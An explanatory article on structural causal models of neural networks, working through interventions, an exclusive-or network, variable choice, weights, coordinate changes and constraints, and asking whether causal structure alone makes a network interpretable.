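# Interpretability of causal variables in structural causal models of neural networks

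## Causal models and what it means to interpret a variable

A structural causal model (SCM) describes a system mathematically as a set of variables, each computed by a function of its direct causes, with rules for what happens when someone sets a variable from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces the approach to the American biologist Sewall Wright and the statistics of the 1920s. Epidemiologists, economists and philosophers now use it to work out the effects of a treatment or policy. Researchers have since applied SCMs to artificial neural networks, which are programs built from many simple numerical units whose connection strengths are learned from data. Each unit becomes a variable, and the network's arithmetic supplies the functions. Anyone who has the network can then compute the effect of any intervention on it exactly, but this doesn't establish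 whether the variables stand for anything a person could name, which is harder to determine.

### Variables, mechanisms and interventions

The standard definition, which Xia, Lee and colleagues, in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has four ingredients. Endogenous variables are those whose values other variables in the model determine. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and a probability distribution describes how often each combination of outside values occurs. Each endogenous variable $V_i$ also has a mechanism, a function $f_i$ that computes its value from its direct causes:

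$$v_i = f_i(pa_i, u_i)$$

Here $pa_i$ stands for the values of the variable's endogenous direct causes (its "parents") and $u_i$ for the values of its exogenous ones. All the randomness enters through the exogenous variables, whose values determine those of all the other variables. The model's graph has an arrow from each parent to its child, and the usual assumption is that no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself.

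Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, a long study of what makes AI models understandable, use a small example about smoking. It has four endogenous variables: a person's age $A$, a set of background conditions $B$ such as socio-economic status and education, whether the person smokes $S$, and whether they develop lung cancer $L$. As an SCM it reads:

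$$A = f_A(U_A), \quad B = f_B(A, U_B), \quad S = f_S(B, U_S), \quad L = f_L(S, B, A, U_L)$$

Age affects background conditions, background conditions affect smoking, and all three affect cancer. Age has no arrow of its own to smoking, so it acts on smoking only through $B$. The four $U$ terms are noise: whatever else makes two people of the same age and background turn out differently. Averaging over independent noise terms turns each mechanism into a conditional probability, and the model then implies

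$$P(A,B,S,L) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(S \mid B)\,P(L \mid S,B,A).$$

An intervention replaces a mechanism. The simplest kind, written $do(S = s)$, deletes $f_S$ and puts the constant $s$ in its place, as if someone forced the person to smoke or not to smoke. The other three mechanisms stay as they were. In the formula, the factor $P(S \mid B)$ drops out:

$$P(A,B,L;\, do(S=s)) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(L \mid s,B,A)$$

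This differs from observing the people who happen to smoke, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of a single age group is badly off and half is well off. In the badly-off half, 40% smoke and a smoker's risk of lung cancer is 20%; in the well-off half, both figures are 10%. Four out of five smokers are then badly off, so the cancer rate among smokers is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%. Under $do(S = \text{smokes})$ everybody smokes, so the two halves count equally and the rate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%. The observed rate is three points higher because bad background conditions make people more likely to smoke and also raise their risk of cancer. The intervention cuts the link from background conditions to smoking but leaves the distributions of age and background conditions unchanged.

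A replacement mechanism can depend on other variables instead of being a constant. Tull and colleagues also consider a public health policy that gives people below 21 a 90% probability of not smoking and does not affect anyone older. The new mechanism for $S$ takes age as an input, so this intervention adds an arrow from age to $S$ in the graph.

Interventions also define what the arrows mean. $X$ is a parent of $Y$ when changing $X$ by intervention can change $Y$ while all the other variables are held at some set of values. Whether $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$ therefore depends on which variables the model includes. If smoking affected cancer only through tar in the lungs, adding a variable for tar would remove the arrow from $S$ to $L$.

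All of this assumes that the mechanisms are causal, meaning that each would stay the same if someone changed another. The same deletion is possible in any network of conditional probabilities, but as Tull and colleagues point out, if the mechanisms aren't causal, the result generally has nothing to do with the process the network describes.

### What an interpretation adds

If we remove the words from the smoking example and keep only the letters, the sets of values and the four functions, every calculation still gives the same result, including the 18% and the 15%, because nothing in the equations connects $S$ with cigarettes. The philosopher McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, accordingly treats the formal model and its interpretation as separate, and holds that they make a statement about the world only when combined.

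Tull and colleagues separate a model's structure (labels for the variables and mechanisms, and how they connect) from its semantics (the set of values for each variable and the function for each mechanism). They define an interpretation as a mapping from parts of the model to terms that people understand. It has two layers. The abstract interpretation gives meanings to variables and mechanisms. For example, a variable may represent brightness, and a function may compute the average rainfall for a season. The concrete interpretation gives meanings to particular values, such as 0 for dark and 1 for bright. The two layers must agree where both exist. One also has to know the variable before interpreting its value, since 0.5 may be a middling brightness for one variable and a middling size for another.

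Both mappings are partial, so some parts of a model may have no meaning. A variable has a concrete interpretation only when every one of its values has a meaning. In the smoking model, $B$ has an abstract interpretation because people understand roughly what "background conditions" covers. But it has no concrete interpretation, because nobody has said which mix of income, schooling and other conditions $B = 3$ would represent. Age, smoking and lung cancer have both kinds of interpretation.

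Another of Tull and colleagues' examples predicts how slippery the ground outside a house will be from the season, through rain and a sprinkler. Its slipperiness variable can take any real value, but the suggested meanings cover only values from 0 to 1. Strictly, then, the variable has no concrete interpretation, although most people would say they understand it perfectly well. An intervention could set it to 7, which the model allows but which has no suggested meaning. Most quantities inside a neural network are also real numbers, so they can have the same problem. The definition also doesn't specify what makes a term understandable to people, so Tull and colleagues call it only semi-formal.

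On McDonald's more demanding account, an interpretation maps each value of each variable to some actual or possible factor in the world, such as an object having a property at a certain time, and must meet three conditions. The values of one variable must exclude each other, as a door's being open excludes its being closed. Together they must cover every possibility. Values of different variables must stand for things that are logically and conceptually independent, because otherwise some interventions would describe impossible situations. A model with one variable for smoking at all and another for smoking more than ten cigarettes a day breaks this last condition, since setting the first to "no" and the second to "yes" describes someone who cannot exist. Whether a model meets these conditions also depends on what one allows to vary. McDonald notes that a left-hand track and a right-hand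 track cannot both be occupied if there is only one train on the line, but they can if there are two.

Interpreting variables rarely causes trouble in epidemiology and economics, because researchers decide what to measure and what each value stands for before writing any equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a study of education and income in the United States. The education variable is 0 for someone with no high school education, 1 for someone who completed high school, 2 for some college, and so on up to 5 for a doctorate. The income variable is a person's yearly pre-tax income in dollars. There is still dispute about how researchers should choose their variables.

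Structural causal models (SCMs) can contain variables that have no meaning. An epidemiologist may add a hidden variable only because she cannot rule out an unknown common cause of two others, and the noise terms of an SCM usually have no interpretation either. Other hidden variables are well understood but have not been measured. A variable's meaning therefore comes from the people who chose it, not from its place in the causal graph.

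### Two things called causal models

Machine learning uses the term "causal model" for two different kinds of object. The neural causal models that Xia and colleagues introduced in 2021 are models of the world. Each variable keeps its ordinary meaning and has its own neural network as its mechanism, while the exogenous variables become random numbers between 0 and 1. The smoking example would need four networks. The network for $S$ would take background conditions and noise as inputs and return whether the person smokes. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) calls models of this type "neural SCMs". In one such model, from *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026), each variable's network returns a probability for every value the variable can take.

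When a causal model describes the world, its mechanisms are the uncertain part. Xia and colleagues proved that for every SCM there is a neural causal model that matches it completely, including on the effects of all interventions. They also proved that training on observational data is almost never enough to find that model, because many settings of the networks reproduce the same data but predict different effects of an intervention. Making the networks larger does not help. They propose adding a known causal graph as an assumption from outside the data. Some effects remain undetermined even then, and their algorithm works out which ones.

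The other kind of causal model describes a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets it out as follows. Take a trained network and a source of inputs, say arithmetic questions put to a language model. The inputs are the exogenous variables. The endogenous variables are the quantities that the network computes on the way to its answer, and the answer itself. The mechanisms are the functions it already uses to compute them. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) has a small instance with two hidden layers:

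$$H_1 = f_1(X), \quad H_2 = f_2(H_1), \quad Y = f_3(H_2)$$

$X$ is the input, $Y$ is the output, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are lists of numbers in between. Setting one number in $H_2$ to zero is the same simple kind of intervention as $do(S = s)$.

The mechanisms of a neural network are known exactly. An intervention in the outside world normally tests an SCM that nobody has seen, whereas *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) notes that interventions on neurons reveal links to all the neurons downstream and so reproduce the architecture that the network's builders designed. The size of an effect on a given input still has to be calculated. Epidemiologists know what their variables mean from the start, but nobody chose the numbers in $H_2$ to measure anything. Training produced them, and any meaning they have must be found afterwards. Tull and colleagues doubt that causal statements about such variables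 make a network any more interpretable until that meaning is found.

The two kinds of model can occur in one system. In a neural causal model of smoking, the mechanism for $S$ is itself a network, and a researcher could treat that network's neurons as variables of a second causal model. $S$ would still mean smoking, but no one would have assigned a meaning to the neurons that compute it. The problem of finding out what a variable means therefore arises in the causal model of the network.

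### Claims about the model and claims about the world

A model-level claim is about how the network computes, while a world-level claim is about the thing the network makes predictions about. Tull and colleagues call these M-type and W-type claims, and illustrate the danger of confusing them with a model that predicts a person's chance of a stroke within five years from their age, profession, exercise habits and body mass index. For one person, the model predicts a 15% chance. LIME, a method that fits a simple linear formula to a model's behaviour around one input, returns coefficients of −0.3 for age, +0.2 for profession, +0.2 for exercise habits and −0.1 for body mass index. Someone who read the negative coefficient for body mass index as medical advice would conclude that the person should gain weight.

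Even if the 15% is exactly right, as Tull and colleagues stipulate, the advice is useless. Changing one of these features in a real person may change the others, and the model may have picked up a correlation that no action can exploit. The model was trained to predict strokes, not to identify what prevents them. LIME's weights reasonably approximate the model's behavior, so the problem does not come from LIME.

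Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that improving the model or the explanation cannot close this gap. Scientists who use networks for discovery usually check that the model's predictions match what happens and that the explanation matches the model. Neither check examines the structure of the phenomenon, so perfect scores on both would still leave open whether the network reaches its answers in the way that nature does. Oh and Jin extend the point to detailed accounts of a network's internal circuits, which carry more information than a list of feature weights, but only about the network. Drawing conclusions about the phenomenon also requires something like independent theory, evidence from systems whose structure is already known, or experiments on the phenomenon itself. The argument seems right as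 far as it goes, and it doesn't count against relying on the model's predictions, since a good track record is still a reason to believe the 15%.

Many explanations of AI systems are meant only to explain the model itself. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observe that "explanation" in explainable AI generally refers to "understanding how a model works, not how the world works".

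An explanation of how a loan applicant could have been accepted is still a claim about the model, even when the bank lends strictly by the model's output. Suppose a rejected applicant is told that £5,000 more in salary and two pets would have changed the answer. This is true of the bank's decision, because the model determines it. But the model uses these features to predict who will repay, and buying two pets does not make anyone more likely to repay.

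We always interpret a network's variables using words for things in the world, so it is easy to confuse claims about the network with claims about the world. "This neuron stands for the patient's age" is a claim about the network. It could be true even if the network predicts strokes badly or age has nothing to do with strokes.

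## How a neural network is written as a causal model

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is large enough to show the whole construction. Its inputs $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, and it computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(a+b), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(a+b-1), \quad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

The function relu leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The hidden neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the units between input and output, and the values they take on a given input are their activations. The output $y$ is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, which logicians call exclusive-or:

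| $a$ | $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Turning these equations into an SCM is mostly relabelling. The inputs $a$ and $b$ are the exogenous variables, which need a probability distribution; here, each pair of values has probability 1/4. The activations $h_1$ and $h_2$ and the output $y$ are endogenous, with the three equations as their mechanisms. In the graph, arrows run from each input to both hidden neurons, and from both hidden neurons to $y$. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) treated a language model with 7 billion parameters the same way, under the heading "the compute graph is the causal graph".

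On input (1,1) the hidden neurons have the values 2 and 1, and $y$ is 0. Under $do(h_2 = 0)$ the first neuron keeps its value of 2, so $y$ rises to 2. On the other three inputs $h_2$ is already 0 and the intervention changes nothing, so the altered network returns the sum $a+b$.

No ordinary input produces an output of 2, or the combination $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 0$. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) prefers to replace an activation with its value on another input, citing the argument that zeros and averages take a network too far from activations it could actually have. That precaution doesn't help here, because $h_2$ is 0 on input (0,1). The intervention $do(h_2 = 0)$ therefore already uses a value from another input, and it still creates a pair of values that never occur together.

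### The 2019 version and the average causal effect

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, stated the correspondence as a proposition. Take a feedforward network, in which every connection runs from one layer to the next, with layers $l_1, \dots, l_n$. It has a corresponding SCM

$$M([l_1, \dots, l_n],\; U,\; [f_1, \dots, f_n],\; P_U)$$

where $f_i$ contains the functions of the neurons in layer $i$, and $P_U$ is the distribution of the exogenous variables $U$. The proof takes a few lines, since each layer is by design a function of the one before. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the reading trivial and credit earlier work with it. Their input neurons are endogenous, with $U$ behind them as unseen causes, because they wanted to intervene on the inputs and measure how much each one affects an output.

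For that purpose they removed the hidden neurons by marginalisation. In a network this means substituting each hidden neuron's equation into the equations that use it, until only inputs and outputs remain. The exclusive-or network becomes

$$y = \mathrm{relu}(a+b) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(a+b-1).$$

Chattopadhyay and colleagues justify removing the hidden units by noting that training data contain only inputs and outputs. The reduced model suits their question, but it no longer contains $h_1$ or $h_2$ to interpret.

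They then define the average causal effect (ACE) of setting an input $x_i$ to a value $\alpha$:

$$ACE^{y}_{do(x_i=\alpha)} = \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i=\alpha)] - \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\big[\mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i=\alpha)]\big]$$

The first term is the average output when $x_i$ has the value $\alpha$ and the other inputs vary as usual. The second is a baseline, the average of the first term over all values $x_i$ might take. Without better information, Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat those values as equally likely.

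For a network that computes exclusive-or, the average causal effect of $a$ depends on the distribution of $b$, although changing $a$ flips the output on every input. If $b$ is 0 or 1 equally often, the average output is ½ under both $do(a=0)$ and $do(a=1)$. The baseline is also ½, so the average causal effect of $a$ is zero. If $b$ is 1 nine times out of ten, the average output is 0.9 under $do(a=0)$ and 0.1 under $do(a=1)$, so with the same baseline the effects are +0.4 and −0.4.

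The measure can still reveal things about a network that its designers didn't expect. In one test, Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a small network on sequences constructed so that the class depended on the first three entries. Their method gave the third entry an effect of zero, even though that entry helped determine the class. The zero was a correct model-level claim, because replacing the third entry with random values changed none of a million predictions, compared with 1,956 for the first entry and 9 for the second.

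Such averages take a lot of computation to calculate directly when there are many inputs, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues approximate them from the means and covariances of the inputs. In *Causal Learning for Socially Responsible AI*, a survey that adopts the same formula, Cheng, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2021) say that methods of this kind are hard to evaluate because nobody knows the true effect of one component on another. That seems too pessimistic for a trained network, since anyone can run it with the intervention in place. The obstacle is the computation needed to average over enough inputs.

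The approximation assumes that no input causes another, although inputs may share a cause, as neighbouring pixels in a photograph do. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes this assumption by adding indirect effects, in which one input affects the output through another. Links between inputs come from the process that generated the data rather than from the network's computation, so a model that includes them partly describes the world. The assumption also fails when a network's outputs become later inputs, as when a language model writes text one word at a time. Loops in the graph would also be a problem, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues unfold the network in time, with a separate copy of each neuron for every step.

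*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the inputs as exogenous and defines the causal model as a pair $(f, P_{\mathbf{U}})$, where $f$ is the network and $P_{\mathbf{U}}$ is the distribution of inputs that represents the behaviour to be explained. The average effect of an intervention therefore depends on the input distribution. If all four input pairs are equally likely, $do(h_2=0)$ raises the average output of the exclusive-or network by 2 × ¼ = 0.5. If (1,1) never occurs, the same intervention has no effect. Treating the inputs as endogenous instead would not change the effect of any intervention on a hidden neuron.

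### Choosing the units

With two hidden neurons, there is little reason to use anything but the neurons as variables, but language models offer more choices. Most are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. A layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on each token separately. A variable could be a neuron, a head, an MLP or a whole layer, and the modeller can also split any of these into a separate variable for each token position.

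Conmy and colleagues describe choosing the units as one step in an ordinary research routine. Researchers pick a behaviour and a set of test sentences, decide on the units, and then intervene repeatedly to remove the parts that don't matter. They often start over with different units until the explanation satisfies them. The choice of units greatly affects the size of the causal model. Conmy and colleagues used a graph with 32,000 arrows for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), which gives every component a separate variable at each token position, reports an average of about 593,000 arrows for the same network on one task, and 25.7 million for the larger Llama-3-8B. Its graphs also grow with the length of the text.

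Researchers often choose the variables in a causal model for convenience. McGrath and colleagues used whole layers because nobody knew the right way to group neurons, though they conceded that layers are probably too coarse. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, has a variable for each attention head and each MLP at each token position. It treats each MLP as one variable only because the researchers had not looked into the MLPs more deeply, and it recommends using single neurons or groups of neurons in future work. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes networks coarsely enough that two very different language networks, BERT and an LSTM, have the same kind of graph. This graph is a grid of representations in which the whole of one row causes each member of the next.

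Grouping several neurons into one variable limits which interventions can be made by setting a variable to a constant. Suppose the exclusive-or network had a single hidden variable $H = (h_1, h_2)$. Setting $H$ to $(2, 0)$ is an ordinary intervention, but no constant value of $H$ sets $h_2$ to 0 while $h_1$ continues to follow the input. That intervention requires giving $H$ a new mechanism, $H = (\mathrm{relu}(a+b),\, 0)$.

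Even after the modeller has chosen the units, the arrows may remain open. Each layer of a transformer adds its outputs to a running total, the residual stream. In McGrath and colleagues' notation, at layer $l$ and token position $t$,

$$z_t^l = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l$$

where $z$ is the running total, $a$ is what the attention heads add and $m$ is what the MLP adds. If the totals are variables, an early layer affects a much later one only through the totals in between. But each total is just the sum of everything added so far, so one can also leave the totals out and draw an arrow from every component to every later one. Conmy and colleagues note that the graph must be faithful to the computation, and that this requirement does not settle which of these graphs to use. Whether one head is a direct cause of another therefore depends on the variables in the model, just as the arrow from smoking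 to cancer depended on whether the model included tar. The graph without the totals has a practical advantage: a researcher can change what one component passes to one other component, by swapping a single term in a sum.

### Weights as constants and as variables

The number −2 in $y = h_1 - 2h_2$ is a weight, one of the connection strengths that training adjusts. In the usual construction a weight is a constant inside a mechanism and doesn't appear in the graph at all. Turning it into a variable takes one extra equation:

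$$W = -2, \quad y = h_1 + W h_2$$

$W$ is now an endogenous variable with no parents and a constant mechanism. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), a theoretical treatment of causal models of networks, gives input variables this form, and an intervention overwrites the constant to feed in a particular input. A weight can have the same form.

Intervening on $W$ means editing the network. Under $do(W = 0)$ the output is $h_1$ on every input, the same as under $do(h_2 = 0)$, because $h_2$ affects the output only through this weight. If $h_2$ also fed a second output, setting the neuron to 0 would change both outputs, while setting $W$ to 0 would change only one. *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2023) compares weights to switches between neurons that can be changed to see what the system does, and says that relatively little research on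 explaining networks has tried this. In a transformer, editing a weight affects the computation at every token position, because all positions share the same weights.

Unlike a neuron, a weight also can't be interpreted by comparing the inputs on which it takes different values. The activation $h_2$ is 1 on some inputs and 0 on others, so one can ask what the inputs in each group have in common. The weight $W$ is −2 on every input, so no pattern in the inputs can suggest what −2 stands for as opposed to, say, −1.5. $W$ changes only when someone edits the network or during training, which this model leaves out.

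### The same network in other coordinates

The neurons are not the only variables that describe the hidden layer exactly. Define

$$k_1 = h_1 - h_2, \quad k_2 = h_2, \quad\text{so that}\quad y = k_1 - k_2.$$

The network returns the same output on every input, and the old variables can be recovered from the new ones, since $h_1 = k_1 + k_2$ and $h_2 = k_2$. But the new variables are easier to interpret. $k_1$ is 0 on input (0,0) and 1 on the other three, so it is the logical OR of the inputs. $k_2$ is 1 only on (1,1), so it is their AND. The output is OR minus AND, which is how many people would explain exclusive-or. The original coordinates also give a correct, though less familiar, explanation, in which $h_1$ counts the inputs that are on and the output is that count, with 2 subtracted when both are on.

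Geiger and colleagues call such a rewriting a bijective translation. An invertible map turns each full setting of the old variables into a setting of the new ones. The new mechanisms translate a setting back into the old variables, apply the old mechanisms, and translate the result forward again. Geiger and colleagues prove that the two models agree under matching interventions, but setting a new variable may correspond to a more complicated intervention in the old model. For example, carrying out $do(k_2 = 0)$ on the neurons requires setting $h_2$ to 0 and changing the mechanism of $h_1$ to $\mathrm{relu}(a+b) - \mathrm{relu}(a+b-1)$, so that $k_1$ keeps its value.

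For this reason $k_2$ and $h_2$ are different causal variables, even though they are equal on every input. On (1,1), $do(h_2 = 0)$ leaves $h_1$ at 2 and gives $y = 2$, whereas $do(k_2 = 0)$ leaves $k_1$ at 1 and gives $y = 1$. If the network computes OR minus AND, switching off the AND should give $y = 1$. The intervention on $k_2$ changes both neurons, taking $(h_1, h_2)$ from (2,1) to (1,0).

Reading $k_1$ and $k_2$ as facts about the inputs still conflicts with McDonald's condition that different variables must stand for logically independent things. An intervention can set $k_1$ to 0 and $k_2$ to 1, which makes the output −1, but on this reading that would mean both inputs are on and neither is. The variables make more sense as the network's internal records of those facts, since records can contradict each other. The equations also don't single out $k_1$ and $k_2$ as the right variables.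 With $j_1 = h_1 - 2h_2$ and $j_2 = h_2$, the first hidden variable already equals the correct output, and the output layer copies it. All three sets of variables give equally valid causal models of the network.

### Whether a deterministic network qualifies

In many definitions of an SCM, every endogenous variable has its own exogenous cause, which usually represents noise. *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023) requires exactly one for each variable, and the general definition in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has the same form. The hidden neurons of a trained network have no such causes. The values of $a$ and $b$ determine everything else, so one might doubt that the network is an SCM.

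A deterministic network can still be written as an SCM, because a mechanism may ignore its noise term. *Neural Network Attributions* notes in its appendix that not every variable in an SCM needs noise, and that researchers have studied deterministic causal systems in their own right. Geiger and colleagues leave probability out of their definition. For networks that use random numbers, such as image diffusion models, McGrath and colleagues add an exogenous variable for each source of randomness. Noise in the smoking example stood for everything the model omitted, but a network's equations include everything that affects its output, apart from matters such as rounding in the hardware.

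Determinism makes the causal structure harder to learn from observation alone. On the four possible inputs, $h_2$ is 1 exactly when $h_1$ is 2. Someone who only watched the network could predict $y$ perfectly from $h_1$ ($y$ is 1 when $h_1$ is 1 and 0 otherwise) and would have no evidence of an arrow from $h_2$ to $y$. If $h_2$ had some independent noise, it would sometimes differ from the value $h_1$ predicts, and the data would then show its effect on $y$. But the network's equations already contain the arrow, and a single intervention, $do(h_2 = 0)$ on input (1,1), is enough to confirm it.

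### Variables that cannot be set independently

The other formal difficulty arises when one model contains both neurons and a feature computed from them. Suppose the model has $h_1$, $h_2$ and $k_1$, with $k_1 = h_1 - h_2$ as an ordinary mechanism. Then $do(k_1 = 0)$ changes a number that no other equation uses, so $y$ stays the same. The feature appears to have no effect, although it is part of the same hidden state as the neurons. A standard SCM also allows interventions on all its variables at once, including one that sets $h_1 = 2$, $h_2 = 1$ and $k_1 = 0$, even though $h_1 - h_2$ is then 1.

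*Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) discusses the same problem with cholesterol. In the simplest version, total cholesterol is the sum of a low-density and a high-density part. No one can set the parts to 120 and 70 and the total to 180, because the total consists of the parts and is not an effect of them. Weight in pounds and weight in kilograms are related in a similar way.

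Beckers and colleagues solve this by adding a set of permitted states to the variables and mechanisms, such as the states in which the total equals the sum of its two parts. Interventions can then lead only to permitted states. If the mechanisms still fix both parts, raising the total leads to no state, and any statement about the result is vacuously true. Beckers and colleagues therefore introduce an operation that lets whoever intervenes specify which variables to disconnect from their mechanisms, so that those variables can change to satisfy the constraint.

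In the exclusive-or network on input (1,1), with the constraint $k_1 = h_1 - h_2$, the effect of setting $k_1$ to 0 is ambiguous because it depends on which variables are disconnected. Disconnecting $h_1$ leaves $h_2$ at 1, so $h_1$ falls to 1 and $y$ is −1. Disconnecting $h_2$ instead leaves $h_1$ at 2, so $h_2$ rises to 2 and $y$ is −2. Disconnecting both lets $h_1$ and $h_2$ take any pair of equal values, so $y$ could be any number.

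A geometric example from Beckers and colleagues also explains the difference between $h_2$ and $k_2$. A point in the plane has coordinates $X$ and $Y$, as well as a distance and an angle from the origin. One can change $X$ by sliding the point sideways, which preserves $Y$, or along the line to the origin, which preserves the angle. Even if both moves set $X$ to the same value, the point ends up in different places. Similarly, the result of setting the second coordinate to 0 in the network depends on whether $h_1$ or $k_1$ is held fixed.

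A researcher can use one coordinate system at a time, as Geiger and colleagues' translation does, and the choice of coordinates then determines what stays fixed. Or she can keep neurons and features together, add the constraint, and state what she disconnects. Beckers and colleagues suggest that constraints could also join a detailed model to a simpler one that summarises it, but they leave approximate summaries to future work. Under either approach, "setting the feature to zero" specifies an experiment on the network only if it is also clear which other quantities keep their values.

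## Whether causal structure makes a model interpretable

A trained network is easy to write as an SCM, and many researchers treat the result as interpretable, or nearly so. Some mean only to name a family of methods, while others hold that a system's causal model is itself the explanation of the system.

### The claim in its different forms

The survey *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, 2020) uses "causal interpretable models" for models that aim to answer causal questions about their decisions, such as what effect a particular filter in an image network has on its predictions. Researchers usually answer such questions from the network's SCM, and Cheng and colleagues call models "causally interpretable" on the same basis. The survey also takes from Pearl a scale with three levels of interpretability. The lowest concerns what one can infer from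 seeing a value, the middle one what would happen if someone set it, and the highest why something happened and what would have happened otherwise. The scale does not cover what the variables stand for.

Harradon and colleagues, covered in the same survey, held that effective interpretability requires a causal model of the network that people can understand. So they extracted concepts from the network, such as a cat's eyes and ears, and built an SCM linking the input, these concepts and the output.

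Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, reviewed 51 publications and found a line of work that treats access to a system's causal model as an explanation of the system. In this work, a model built on a causal structure is "inherently an interpretable model", and so is a causal model whose inner workings are visible, for instance as a graph. The systems they describe in this category mostly have variables with familiar names. One of them grades pelvic fractures by combining what a neural network extracts from scans with the patient's age. Such systems suggest that people can read causal graphs of named quantities, but they don't show how much the names help.

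Karimi (2026) makes the most ambitious version of the claim in *Position*, arguing that the true SCM of the relevant system is both necessary and sufficient for explainable AI. He lists six questions that explanations are meant to answer, from what explains the distribution of the data to why a decision would have differed for another input. The proof of sufficiency is short because Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches what the true SCM predicts. The theorem therefore guarantees that the answers are correct, but not that people will understand them. Karimi says that keeping track of billions of low-level nodes "does not scale to human comprehension", and he wants researchers to group them into variables that people can understand.

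Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network's internal parts compute its output, is also sometimes defined in terms of causality. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of the term. In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it discovers causal mechanisms among the network's intermediate representations that explain at least part of how the input leads to the output. This excludes tests that only compare inputs with outputs and findings that an activation merely correlates with something.

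A few researchers want a stricter definition that requires the complete causal pathway. Their example is a language model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". Some of its attention heads attend to an earlier "A", and others attend to the token after it. Under the stricter definition, these "induction heads" would be only part of an explanation, which would also have to cover how the model detects the repeating pattern and how it uses the heads' output to make the prediction.

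Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require explanations to be about the model, to refer to real entities inside it, to be falsifiable and to be "causal-mechanistic". Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), describes the last condition as a continuous step-by-step chain from cause to phenomenon. None of the four conditions requires the entities to have a meaning, although a description like "looks for an earlier A" does give one to an attention head. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an "interpretation" structurally, as a causal graph that explains the network's computation graph and is much smaller, so a graph could meet the definition before anyone had named its variables.

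### Tull and colleagues' argument

Tull and colleagues start from the point that a causal model has no interpretation of its own. Anyone who states such a model must treat its variables as causes and effects and its functions as mechanisms, but need not hold any view of what the variables and functions represent.

The variables in a causal model of a neural network are often computational units without a meaning, although the inputs and outputs usually have one. For instance, the tokens that enter a transformer mostly correspond to words, but the lists of numbers that its attention heads compare have no fixed meaning by default. Tull and colleagues say that a neuron's weights are not readily interpretable either.

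They therefore argue that statements about how such variables depend on each other do little for understanding. Suppose that raising unit 2,113 in one layer by 1 lowers unit 87 in the next by 0.3. Even if this is exactly right, someone could learn millions of such facts without being able to say what the network is doing. Carloni and colleagues report a similar complaint from Kovalerchuk and colleagues, who use "quasi-explanations" to mean explanations whose terms, such as weights and hidden layers, are foreign to the field concerned and make sense only to data scientists.

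Treating the network as causal adds nothing formally new. SCMs are most valuable for predicting the results of interventions that nobody can carry out, such as forcing a whole population to smoke. But in a trained network, every variable is observed and anyone can perform the intervention. Tull and colleagues grant that the causal view helps clarify what many explanation methods do.

We also learn less from the graph than we did in the smoking example, where the missing arrow from age to smoking was informative. In a fully connected network, every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. Tull and colleagues note that inputs to trained deep networks rarely have exactly zero influence on an output, so researchers measure the strength of influences instead. They also point out that one can view linear formulas and decision trees as deterministic causal models. So being a causal model in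 this sense doesn't distinguish a short decision tree, which most people find easy to follow, from a large language model.

The step about dependence is the most open to dispute, and Tull and colleagues qualify it with "arguably". It is convincing when none of the variables has a meaning. But if switching off one attention head stops a model from naming capital cities, we learn something about the head even though it has no name, because we know what the output means. Tull and colleagues also describe intervening on an unnamed variable as a way to try to interpret it. Their argument shows that causal structure is not enough for interpretability, but causal experiments may still help.

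### Renaming the variables

Removing the words from the smoking example left every calculation unchanged, and the same is true of renaming a network's hidden variables. Take a network's causal model $M$ and rename them by a one-to-one rule $\sigma$, leaving every function as it was. Call the result $M^{\sigma}$. For every input $u$, hidden variable $V$ and value $v$,

$$Y^{M}_{do(V=v)}(u) = Y^{M^{\sigma}}_{do(\sigma(V)=v)}(u)$$

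where $Y$ is the output. The two sides are equal because they describe the same arithmetic in the same order.

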